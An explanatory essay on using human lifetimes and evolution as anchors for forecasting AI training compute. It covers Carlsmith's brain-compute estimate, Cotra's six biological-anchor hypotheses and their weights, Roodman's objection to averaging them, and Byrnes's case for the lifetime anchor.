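# Human lifetimes and machine-learning training runs as units for comparing the compute used in learning

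## Brain learning, training runs and the compute each uses

A human brain does very roughly the equivalent of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) between birth and its early thirties. Forecasters have used this number to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system with human-level abilities, because the human brain is the only existing proof that such abilities are possible. Some treat growing up as the counterpart of training an AI and start from 10²⁴. Others point out that natural selection produced much of the brain's ability to learn before the person was born, and they include the computation in that history, which raises the total to roughly 10⁴¹. A third group trusts neither figure and works mainly from the record of existing AI systems.

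These estimates are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures the number per second. In this field, "compute" means either computing power or the total amount of computation used. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the two figures above differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

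### How a network learns a game

A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the numbers in a neural network, called its weights or parameters, from their starting values to those of the finished model. For example, an engineer who wants a program that can play a simple arcade game might set up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a move. The network has millions of weights, which start out random, so it plays badly at first. After each batch of play, a method called gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it in that direction. After many repetitions, the network plays well.

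The engineer then fixes the weights and uses the network to play. This is called inference, and each use takes far less compute than the training did. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. Language models follow the same pattern. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of their training, they repeatedly predict the next piece of text, and gradient descent uses the error in each prediction to adjust the weights.

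Before the run starts, the engineer has to choose the settings that gradient descent does not determine, called hyperparameters. These include the size of the network and the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the network is. The engineer might try twenty combinations, train a network with each, and keep the network that plays best. This process consists of two nested searches. The engineer looks for a good way of learning in the outer loop, and each candidate network learns the game in the inner loop.

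Real projects have the same structure, though the outer search is usually better informed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown, Ben Mann and colleagues (2020), describes training eight versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The number of layers ranged from 12 in the smallest version to 96 in the largest, and the smallest had six times the learning rate of the 13-billion-parameter version. Two members of the team used patterns from earlier training runs to guide the choice of model size and data, so the team didn't have to repeat the largest run to find good settings.

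Writers disagree about which processes to call "outer" and "inner", and the disagreement is about more than wording. In Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), which uses a Pac-Man player as its example, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the game-playing program it edits is the inner one. Brown and colleagues also treat pretraining as the outer loop, but their inner loop is in-context learning, a finished model's ability to learn a new task from instructions or examples in its current input, with no change to its weights.

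Biology, like machine learning, has one search nested inside another. Natural selection changes genomes over many generations, and each animal's brain learns within one life. Much of the dispute is about how these two processes correspond to those in machine learning. If natural selection corresponds to the engineer's search for good settings, then a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run. If natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, then the training run corresponds to evolution, and a lifetime corresponds to what the model does after training.

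### The compute in a human lifetime

The figure of 10²⁴ is a speed multiplied by a length of time, and the speed is the harder of the two to estimate. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. He gives most weight to a method that counts the signals brain cells send each other. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his shorter account, sets out the arithmetic.

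Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical impulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second.

Each spike that arrives at a synapse changes the receiving neuron a little. A very simple model of that change takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which brings the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for all 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed to model the slower changes by which the brain learns plausibly falls within the same range,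 and that modelling the brain's other chemical and electrical signals adds little.

The central estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Carlsmith thinks this speed is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These probabilities are personal judgments, and the evidence is mixed. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron could suggest 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and extrapolating from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so a model that tracks every one may be doing unnecessary work. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers somewhat stronger.

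A brain does not literally perform FLOP, and the estimate does not require it to. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would do. The estimate also assumes sufficient memory, fast enough data transfer and, above all, the right software, which training is meant to find.

The length of time comes from Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, who supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. So:

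10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Almost all the uncertainty is in the first factor, the brain's FLOP/s. Counting to age 18 instead of 32 lowers the total to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and counting from conception makes no material difference. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and at full speed would take about a month to perform the central estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP.

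The total includes everything the brain does in those years, whether the person is sleeping, walking or studying. This makes the comparison with a training run more reasonable than it may seem, because the usual count for a training run also covers running the network as well as adjusting it.

### The compute in a training run

For language models there is a simple rule, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model reads text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. To process one token it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Gradient descent then needs a backward pass through the network to find out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because it has to compute two sets of quantities,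 one for the weights and one for the signals passing between layers. That adds 4 FLOP and makes 6 in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Brown and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model, which had 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a third of the central figure for a human lifetime.

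The rule is approximate because it leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention typically accounts for less than 10 percent of the total compute in models like GPT-3. The rule also needs to be corrected for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a cross-check based on hardware, which multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, often around 0.3 for large language models.

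These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. A more important limit is that, by convention, the figure covers only the training of a system's final version. In the arcade example, the engineer would report the compute used in the winning run and leave out the nineteen others. The 10²⁴ for a human lifetime has a far larger omission, since it excludes the compute natural selection used to produce a brain that could learn so well. Whether that omission is reasonable depends on which alignment of the loops one accepts.

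### Cotra's six hypotheses

Ajeya Cotra's report, also written at Open Philanthropy, used this comparison to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. People still argue about the comparison in the terms the report set. In a lay summary titled *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes the report's question as when it will become affordable to train a model, by fairly crude trial and error, to do the hardest tasks that humans do. Cotra warned when releasing the draft that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". The report gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which otherwise credits the report with great foresight, concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

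The report divides its probability among six hypotheses about how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, rather than relying on one biological comparison. Three of them differ only in horizon length, which is how much experience, in human-equivalent time, a model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. An arcade game that awards points every few seconds has a short horizon, while a game whose winner is known only after an hour may have a much longer one.

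| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Training takes about as much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment for less efficient machine methods. | 10²⁷ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain gets a useful signal about every half-minute of experience. | 10³¹ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network gets a signal about every nine hours. | 3 × 10³⁴ |
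| Neural network, long horizon | The same network gets a signal about once a year. | 10³⁸ |
| Genome anchor | The network runs at a similar speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and its signals come years apart. | 3 × 10³³ |
| Evolution anchor | Training takes about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. | 10⁴¹ |

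The lifetime median rises to about 10²⁸ once Cotra gives less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. Only the lifetime and evolution anchors base their estimates on the total computation in a biological process. The neural network hypotheses use the brain's computation per second and take the rest from trends in machine learning. In a 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI notes that these hypotheses do not really correspond to any biological process, and that they may be better read as estimates of the compute needed to train a model as good as a brain.

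### Matching roles and matching costs

Two claims often appear together in this debate. The first is that a certain period of biological learning plays the same role as a training run. The second is that, because the roles are the same, the compute that biology used predicts the compute that machines will need.

A child who practises an arcade game for an afternoon and a network that goes through a training run on the same game both learn to play it. Someone can accept that comparison and still expect the two to use very different amounts of compute. The network might need a hundred thousand games where the child needs twenty, and so use more compute. Or it might use less, because most of what the child's brain does that afternoon has nothing to do with the game.

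Cotra's treatment of the lifetime anchor is a worked case. She is sceptical that a lifetime is the right comparison, but for the purposes of that hypothesis she grants it, and even then she does not set the cost at 10²⁴. She multiplies by about 1,000, in part because existing models already train on far more experience than a person has in a lifetime. She calls the choice of factor somewhat arbitrary, and the spread she puts around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. In effect the hypothesis has the form

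training compute = r × 10²⁴ FLOP

where r stands for how much less efficient the machine's learning is than the brain's. Agreement about roles does nothing to fix r. A person who is sure that lifetimes correspond to training runs, but has no idea of r, has learned almost nothing about what a training run will cost.

Evidence on r is also hard to interpret while the brain's speed remains so uncertain. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and it did not transform the world economy. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, PaLM used 2.5 lifetimes of compute, so r for the methods of 2022 must have been higher than 2.5. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, PaLM used about a fortieth of a lifetime, and its limitations are not evidence against a one-to-one match.

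A forecaster can also treat the computation in evolution as a rough ceiling on what training should need while denying that gradient descent corresponds to natural selection. Karnofsky considers the evolution estimate very conservative because he thinks machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. Some critics accept none of these estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejects the report's whole method and expects powerful AI sooner than the report's forecast, according to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022).

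## The case for estimating from machine-learning training runs

Cotra put 65 percent of her probability on the three neural network hypotheses. These take only the brain's speed from biology and estimate the amount of training from how existing networks behave as they grow. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to decide whether a training run resembles a childhood or the whole of evolution.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI podcast AXRP, Cotra said that earlier forecasts based on the brain had left out the cost of training. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil had looked for the date when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost only $1,000 or $10,000, and such forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. But the computer would also need the right program, and finding that program takes training.

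She also rejected the more obvious method of plotting what AI could do in past decades and extending the line, because people can't agree on what to plot. Compute at least has a unit, but one person measuring what AI can do might count jobs and say that it had automated 0.1 percent of them and was a thousand years away, while another might count abilities and say that it had already mastered vision, hearing, movement and language and only had to combine them.

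### From the brain's speed to the size of a network

Cotra starts from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raises it to 10¹⁶ for a transformative model built with 2020 methods. A model could transform the economy without matching every human ability, which might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten. But human designs are often about a hundred times worse than natural ones. An eye, for example, has a higher resolution than a camera, takes up less space and needs less energy to make. Together, these two factors give the tenfold increase.

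Her unit is FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it spends on three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. Without this correction, speeding up a small model would make it look like a large one.

The next step converts computing speed into a number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra expects a model working at a human pace to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, a range that covers how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settles on about 30 FLOP per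 parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in the largest version of GPT-3.

### From the size of a network to the cost of training it

Cotra's formula for the compute in a training run has three factors:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (horizon length) × (number of data points)

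The horizon length is the number of subjective seconds that each data point takes. Her central estimate for the number of data points is 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74 percent.

This relationship is central to the case because it comes from measurements of real training runs. Cotra relied mainly on Kaplan and colleagues, who had studied language models with up to about a billion parameters. GPT-3 then extended the pattern to 175 billion parameters, and the same group found a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. Cotra told Filan that the record was about as good as anyone could have hoped for, but it was only a year old and covered few kinds of model. Her forecast extends the pattern by another factor of 1,700.

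For a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula calls for about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Suppose that each one takes 32 subjective seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

Now suppose that each takes a subjective year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds:

10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁷) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Both cases use the same network and the same number of data points, so the millionfold difference comes entirely from the horizon length. A medium horizon of about nine hours gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

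Cotra's published medians, which run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, are somewhat lower. She combined a wide probability distribution for each factor instead of multiplying single central values as above. The gap is largest in the short case, at about a factor of 20. That is small compared with the range of her estimates for the compute a transformative model needs, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude, though it would be a serious discrepancy in most calculations.

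### What counts as one data point

Horizon length varies widely between tasks. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback immediately. A program playing StarCraft, a strategy game, may have to finish a ten-minute match before it gets feedback. A student who works on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer gets one data point per hour, and an animal whose only feedback is whether it reproduces gets one per lifetime.

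A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If a teacher marks only one answer in ten, a network needs ten times as many examples, but it can work through them in parallel. In a long-horizon task such as making coffee, it has to fetch the pot, boil the water and pour before anyone can judge the result. Cotra treated the two separately because she thought existing training runs already reflected a typical amount of noise, whereas their horizons were getting longer. Game-playing systems had horizons of roughly seven seconds in 2015 and five to ten minutes in 2020.

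Cotra's argument for a very long horizon begins with how slowly networks learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. A model that took over large parts of the economy would constantly face unfamiliar tasks, and nobody could supply that much practice for each one, so it would have to learn skills about as efficiently as a person does. Gradient descent had not come close to that efficiency after decades of use, so Cotra expected researchers to use it to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, which is called meta-learning. A trainer might have to watch two such models for months each to find out which was better at learning a complex skill. Natural selection probably had a similar delay when it improved animals' ability to learn, since each generation lasted months or years.

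The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefits appear, and human trainers could reward a model's early steps in the same way. A decision that takes months may also break down into short pieces of reasoning, each of which a model can learn separately. And some long-term skills may be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although by Cotra's figures a typical match lasts about twenty. It still beat human players because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

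Real training would mix short and long data points, and the average length is very sensitive to the mixture. If just 1 percent of the data points took a year each, the average would be at least three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which horizons rise in tenfold steps from one second to a billion seconds, with each step taking a fixed share of the remaining data. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Some researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next would account for nearly all the training compute, which would make the horizon short. She initially favoured long horizons but ended up very uncertain.

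The formula is consistent with the fact that no AI model in 2020 could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumed that doing so would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with about 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020, far more than such a model was worth. The lack of such a model is only weak support for the formula, since many other theories also predict it. A better test would be a puzzle game that takes an hour to solve and gives no score along the way. Cotra said she would shift towards short horizons if a model learned such a game with much less compute than a one-hour horizon implies.

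Horizon length has proved hard to estimate. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review of the idea, concludes that it is difficult to use for numerical predictions of training compute, though it may still give qualitative insight. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rules out the shortest horizon because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being human-level. But horizon length is the length of experience behind each learning signal, not the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do a day's work, that supports the short-horizon hypothesis, because it shows that learning from short signals can produce the ability to do long tasks.

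### Raising the lifetime estimate by a factor of 1,000

Cotra gave four reasons for multiplying the compute in a human lifetime by about 1,000.

The most direct argument is based on the amount of data used in training. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, counting a lifetime as 32 years. OpenAI's Dota program played for about 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar for about 10,000, and none of the three was close to transformative. GPT-3 used less compute than one human lifetime because its network is far smaller than the brain. A network that used as much compute per second as the brain would need 10²⁶ FLOP to run for 100 lifetimes, or about 3 × 10²⁶ including gradient descent's backward pass. That is not far below Cotra's median of 10²⁷.

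Her next reason follows from the formula. A network that does ten times as much computing per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, so it also needs more data, and its training compute rises by nearly a factor of 100. If human-designed networks must be larger than the brain to do the same work, they therefore need more training compute both because they do more computing per second and because they need more data.

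She also drew on a comparison of human-made devices with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report. He found that the devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought the brain's computing speed was more like the energy needed to run a device, and the compute in a lifetime more like the cost of making one, so the larger penalty seemed appropriate to her. This analogy is between quite different things, and it is the weakest of the four reasons.

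Finally, babies may be born with some knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects move. Researchers would have to find a way to build in the same knowledge or use extra training to make up for its absence. Steven Byrnes has replied that Cotra's treatment of the lifetime anchor counts some difficulties twice.

Even after this adjustment, the lifetime anchor conflicts with the pattern in existing training runs. The formula implies that a network of the size Cotra expected would need 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, which comes to over 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP even if each data point lasted only one second. That is thousands of times the lifetime median. Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. The first is that a transformative model might need only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, with a similar number of parameters and a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds. The formula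 then gives between 10²³ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model's design would have to be thousands of times more efficient than the brain's. The second is that researchers might manage, within two to five years of trying, to train a large network on far less data than the trend predicts, though Cotra knew of no plausible way to do that.

### The argument from markets

Cotra also objected on economic grounds. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the compute in a human lifetime would have cost roughly $10 million. Several companies could have spent a hundred times as much. If that had been enough to train a model capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold, somebody should already have trained one, or AI should at least have been earning far more than it was. Cotra considered this major evidence against the lifetime anchor.

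She applied the argument to all six hypotheses by lowering the probability at the low end of each distribution. AlphaStar, one of the most expensive training runs up to that time, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, so she assigned roughly zero probability to a smaller amount being enough. She made no change above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion, because a company might well hesitate to spend that much. Between these two amounts, she reduced the probability by a proportion that shrank steadily with each order of magnitude. The lifetime anchor lost about 30 percent of its probability, the short-horizon hypothesis about 10 percent, and the others less than 5 percent.

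People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that Cotra had too much faith in markets and was ruling out their view in advance. She told Filan that she was ruling it out in a sense, though not absolutely.

A more basic problem is that a company may be able to afford the compute but not know what to run on it. In the interview, Cotra described the lifetime anchor as the case in which researchers manage to write down "the baby's development algorithm". Nobody had done that by 2020, so companies would not have built a transformative model even if 10²⁴ FLOP was plenty and the market was working properly.

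Alexander's *Biological Anchors* argues that if human-level AI took only about 10²⁴ FLOP, OpenAI should have built it by accident while working on a successor to GPT-3. This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3's training method would have produced human-level AI at 10²⁴ FLOP. The argument is weaker for very different algorithms, which a company is unlikely to discover by running the same one for longer.

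Cotra asked about the methods of 2020, plus whatever researchers could develop in two to five years of trying. The market argument is some evidence on that question, because investors would have had strong reason to fund the research if experts had seen a credible route to a much better algorithm. It is very weak evidence about how much compute a good algorithm would need. Methods also improve quickly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for frontier AI by a factor of about three a year, against the 1.3 that Cotra assumed. At a factor of three a year, a model that needed 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of 2020 would need only about 4 × 10²⁷ five years later.

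Even without the market argument, the case for the lifetime anchor is weak. Cotra first tried giving all six hypotheses equal weight. If they share 90 percent of the probability, each gets 15 percent, and cutting the lifetime anchor's share by 30 percent would leave it with about 10 percent. She gave it 5 percent, mainly because in every comparison she knew of, models needed many more examples than people do.

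### The weights, and an objection to averaging

Cotra set the weights by estimating how likely a given amount of compute was to be enough. She thought there was a 90 percent chance that the compute in evolution, or less, would be enough. Machine learning had already produced useful vision and movement with far less. Training AlphaStar took less compute than she estimated all animal brains perform in one second, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the first tiny animals with neurons. She put the chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough at 80 percent, and used her judgment to divide the rest.

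| Hypothesis | Weight | Cotra's main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | Models need far more examples than people do, and companies had not built a transformative model cheaply. |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | Learning to predict what comes next may account for most of the cost. |
| Genome anchor | 10% | The genome's size may indicate how much a model has to learn over long horizons. |
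| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | Better training signals may bring a horizon of months down to hours or days. |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | There may be no shortcut to months or years of experience per data point. |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | The methods of 2020 may be little more efficient than natural selection. |
| None of these | 10% | Training may take more compute than evolution did. |

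These weights are personal judgments, and Cotra said that most of the criticism she received was about them. Equal weights gave a similar median date, and so did using only the three neural network hypotheses. The weights matter much more for the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, which depends heavily on the hypotheses that require the least compute.

One reader who commented on Cotra's post announcing the draft compared the framework to a climate model, because people who disagree with it can change the inputs and see what follows. For example, someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can raise the requirements and slow the rate at which they fall. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky draws the broader conclusion from the same numbers that, over the coming century, the world will probably go from having too little compute to run a human-sized model at all to having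 enough to train one, even by quite conservative estimates.

The researcher David Roodman objected to the way Cotra combined the hypotheses. In an April 2020 review, excerpted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he argued that the hypotheses all measure the same quantity and should agree. Statisticians combine uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the result. Two equally precise estimates of 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP would combine into one centred on 10³⁴, the least unlikely value given both. Averaging the distributions, as Cotra did, leaves one peak at 10²⁷ and another at 10⁴¹.

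Readers of the review replied that the hypotheses are rival claims about which workable approach needs the least compute. If a short horizon is enough, a long one isn't necessary, and no value in between reconciles the two claims. The readers are right about this, and averaging is the correct way to divide belief among rival hypotheses.

Roodman's alternative doesn't depend on the statistical point, though. He proposes a single model with two nested levels of training, in which a lifetime corresponds to one training run and evolution to the researchers' search through designs and hyperparameters. Each complete run is one step of that search. The lifetime anchor then measures the compute for a single run and the evolution anchor measures the compute for the long series of runs that found a good design, so they are no longer competing estimates of the same quantity.

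## The case that one human lifetime corresponds to one training run

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also pairs a lifetime with a training run, but he leaves evolution out of the comparison because engineers do its job. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he sets out the match with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.)

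| Human intelligence | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within one lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

The source code, which the engineers write, sets the size of the network, how gradient descent adjusts it and the score it is trained to raise. It contains no instructions for avoiding ghosts, so the network has to learn that in training. Byrnes thinks the genome is similar. It specifies how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, while nearly all of a person's knowledge comes from experience.

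An article in Asterisk magazine explains how Byrnes divides the brain along these lines. Almost all the knowledge in the cortex and a few other regions is learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem are mostly hardwired, and they produce the rewards that direct the learning, as the game's score does for the Pac-Man player. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where the theory predicts most of the inborn detail. The article's author finds the theory promising but far from validated in its details.

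Byrnes wrote the post to argue against the idea that an automated search, such as gradient descent, will design a human-level AI much as natural selection designed the brain, with engineers unable to explain how the result learns. He thinks automated search suits programs that are complicated but quick to run. A program that recognises trucks, for example, needs a great many details about their shapes and colours, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may rest on a few general principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If each candidate needed months of learning before anyone could test it, an automated search would get too few results to design anything complicated. Engineers would do better to inspect each result, work out what went wrong and run small tests. Byrnes adds that people designed every well-known learning algorithm,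 just as the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds instead of running an evolutionary search for aircraft designs.

Commenters pointed to GPT-3 as an exception because its capacity for in-context learning was produced by gradient descent, not designed by people. Byrnes replied that this ability is too limited to build up a large body of new knowledge. People who compare pretraining with evolution give in-context learning much more weight.

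Another commenter wanted to bring evolution back into the table by adding a top row that compares genomes evolving over millions of generations with software libraries competing over thousands of days. This brings the scheme close to Roodman's. The table still matches a training run with a lifetime, but the extra row is a reminder that the engineers' search also uses compute.

### Four assumptions

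Byrnes's second post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), is about what training would cost. The argument depends on four assumptions, which Byrnes says he doesn't exactly believe and doesn't try to defend there:

1. The key to human intelligence is a learning algorithm.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a new design for one.
3. People are capable of understanding it, though nobody does yet.
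4. Researchers will eventually find it and use it to build transformative AI.

If all four are true, Byrnes considers it plausible (a probability above roughly 25 percent) that industry would have mature systems for training transformative AI within ten years of the discovery, and that training a model from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

This claim is modest enough that a reader could accept everything Byrnes says in the post and still give the lifetime anchor about the 5 percent that Cotra gave it. For example, if the reader gives each of the four assumptions a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent. Multiplying that by 25 percent gives 6 percent for the whole story.

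Each assumption has critics. The writer Gwern rejects the second in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He argues that deep learning has kept improving with scale, now looks like the final approach to AI, and is to a considerable degree the same thing as human intelligence. Byrnes agrees that if the third is false and the brain's algorithm is a messy collection of special tricks, only an automated search could find something that works, and the search's compute would be harder to predict.

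The fourth assumption also requires that researchers find the brain's algorithm before another approach succeeds. Byrnes added a note saying so after a commenter asked why that would happen, given how much effort was going into the alternatives. Language models have improved so much since 2021 that this is now the most doubtful part of his assumptions.

### The cost of a brain-like training run

At the 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a lifetime's compute cost about $10 million. Multiplying by Cotra's inefficiency factor r, about 1,000, gives $10 billion. Byrnes expects r to be well below 1 after engineers have spent a few years refining the algorithm.

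Much of Cotra's evidence for a high r came from the amount of data deep networks need. Under Byrnes's assumptions that evidence doesn't apply, because a brain-like algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain does. Her formula relating a network's size to its data doesn't apply either, because it describes deep networks. Her market argument also fails, because nobody has found the algorithm yet.

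Byrnes also argues that Cotra double-counted the inefficiency of human-made devices when she used it to justify part of the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's estimate already converts synapses and spikes into operations on a chip, so any inefficiency in using chips to do the work of neurons is included in that conversion or in the price of the chips.

Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 5 billion FLOP per joule, uses 200,000 watts, or 10,000 times as much. It would make no sense to multiply that figure by another 1,000, to 200 million watts, on the grounds that human devices are typically 1,000 times worse than natural ones. A commenter pointed out that a modern AI chip performs about a thousand times as many operations per joule as Byrnes had assumed. That lowers the computer's power to about 200 watts, about 10 times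 the brain's, but doesn't affect the logic.

The objection is sound but limited. Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of how much compute is enough with the right software, so it covers the loss from running the brain's algorithm on a chip. It doesn't cover the loss from running a worse algorithm, and Cotra was asking about the methods of 2020. She explicitly set aside breakthroughs of the kind Byrnes assumes, and he wonders in the post whether "disagree" is even the right word. Her point about inborn knowledge also still holds, because engineers with the brain's learning algorithm would still have to supply whatever else a newborn has.

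To explain why r could be below 1, Byrnes compares two ways of producing a simple rhythm. Some circuits of about 30 neurons pass a wave of activity round and round in a loop. An engineer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write a single line of code:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is the time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point. The line of code needs far less compute than the simulation. An r of 1 corresponds roughly to the compute needed to simulate the neurons, so an engineer who understood what the neurons were doing should be able to use less. Chips are also about ten million times faster than neurons, so they can run step-by-step methods that would be far too slow in a brain.

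The example shows that some circuits can be replaced by much simpler computations, but a rhythm is unusually easy to describe, and the ability to learn a language may not be. Carlsmith's central figure also already assumes much less computation than a detailed simulation would need, with only about ten FLOP for each of the 10¹⁴ spikes that arrive at synapses every second. To reduce it by a factor of 100 or more, the engineer would have to find an algorithm that doesn't need most of the spikes. That may be possible, since neurons are noisy and partly redundant, but nobody can know how much computation such an algorithm would save before finding it.

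The $10 million figure is also at least as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the compute for one lifetime costs $1 billion at 2020 prices, even with r equal to 1. The figure covers only a single run, and Byrnes thinks one or two full runs might be enough, along with many smaller experiments to find good settings, as with GPT-3.

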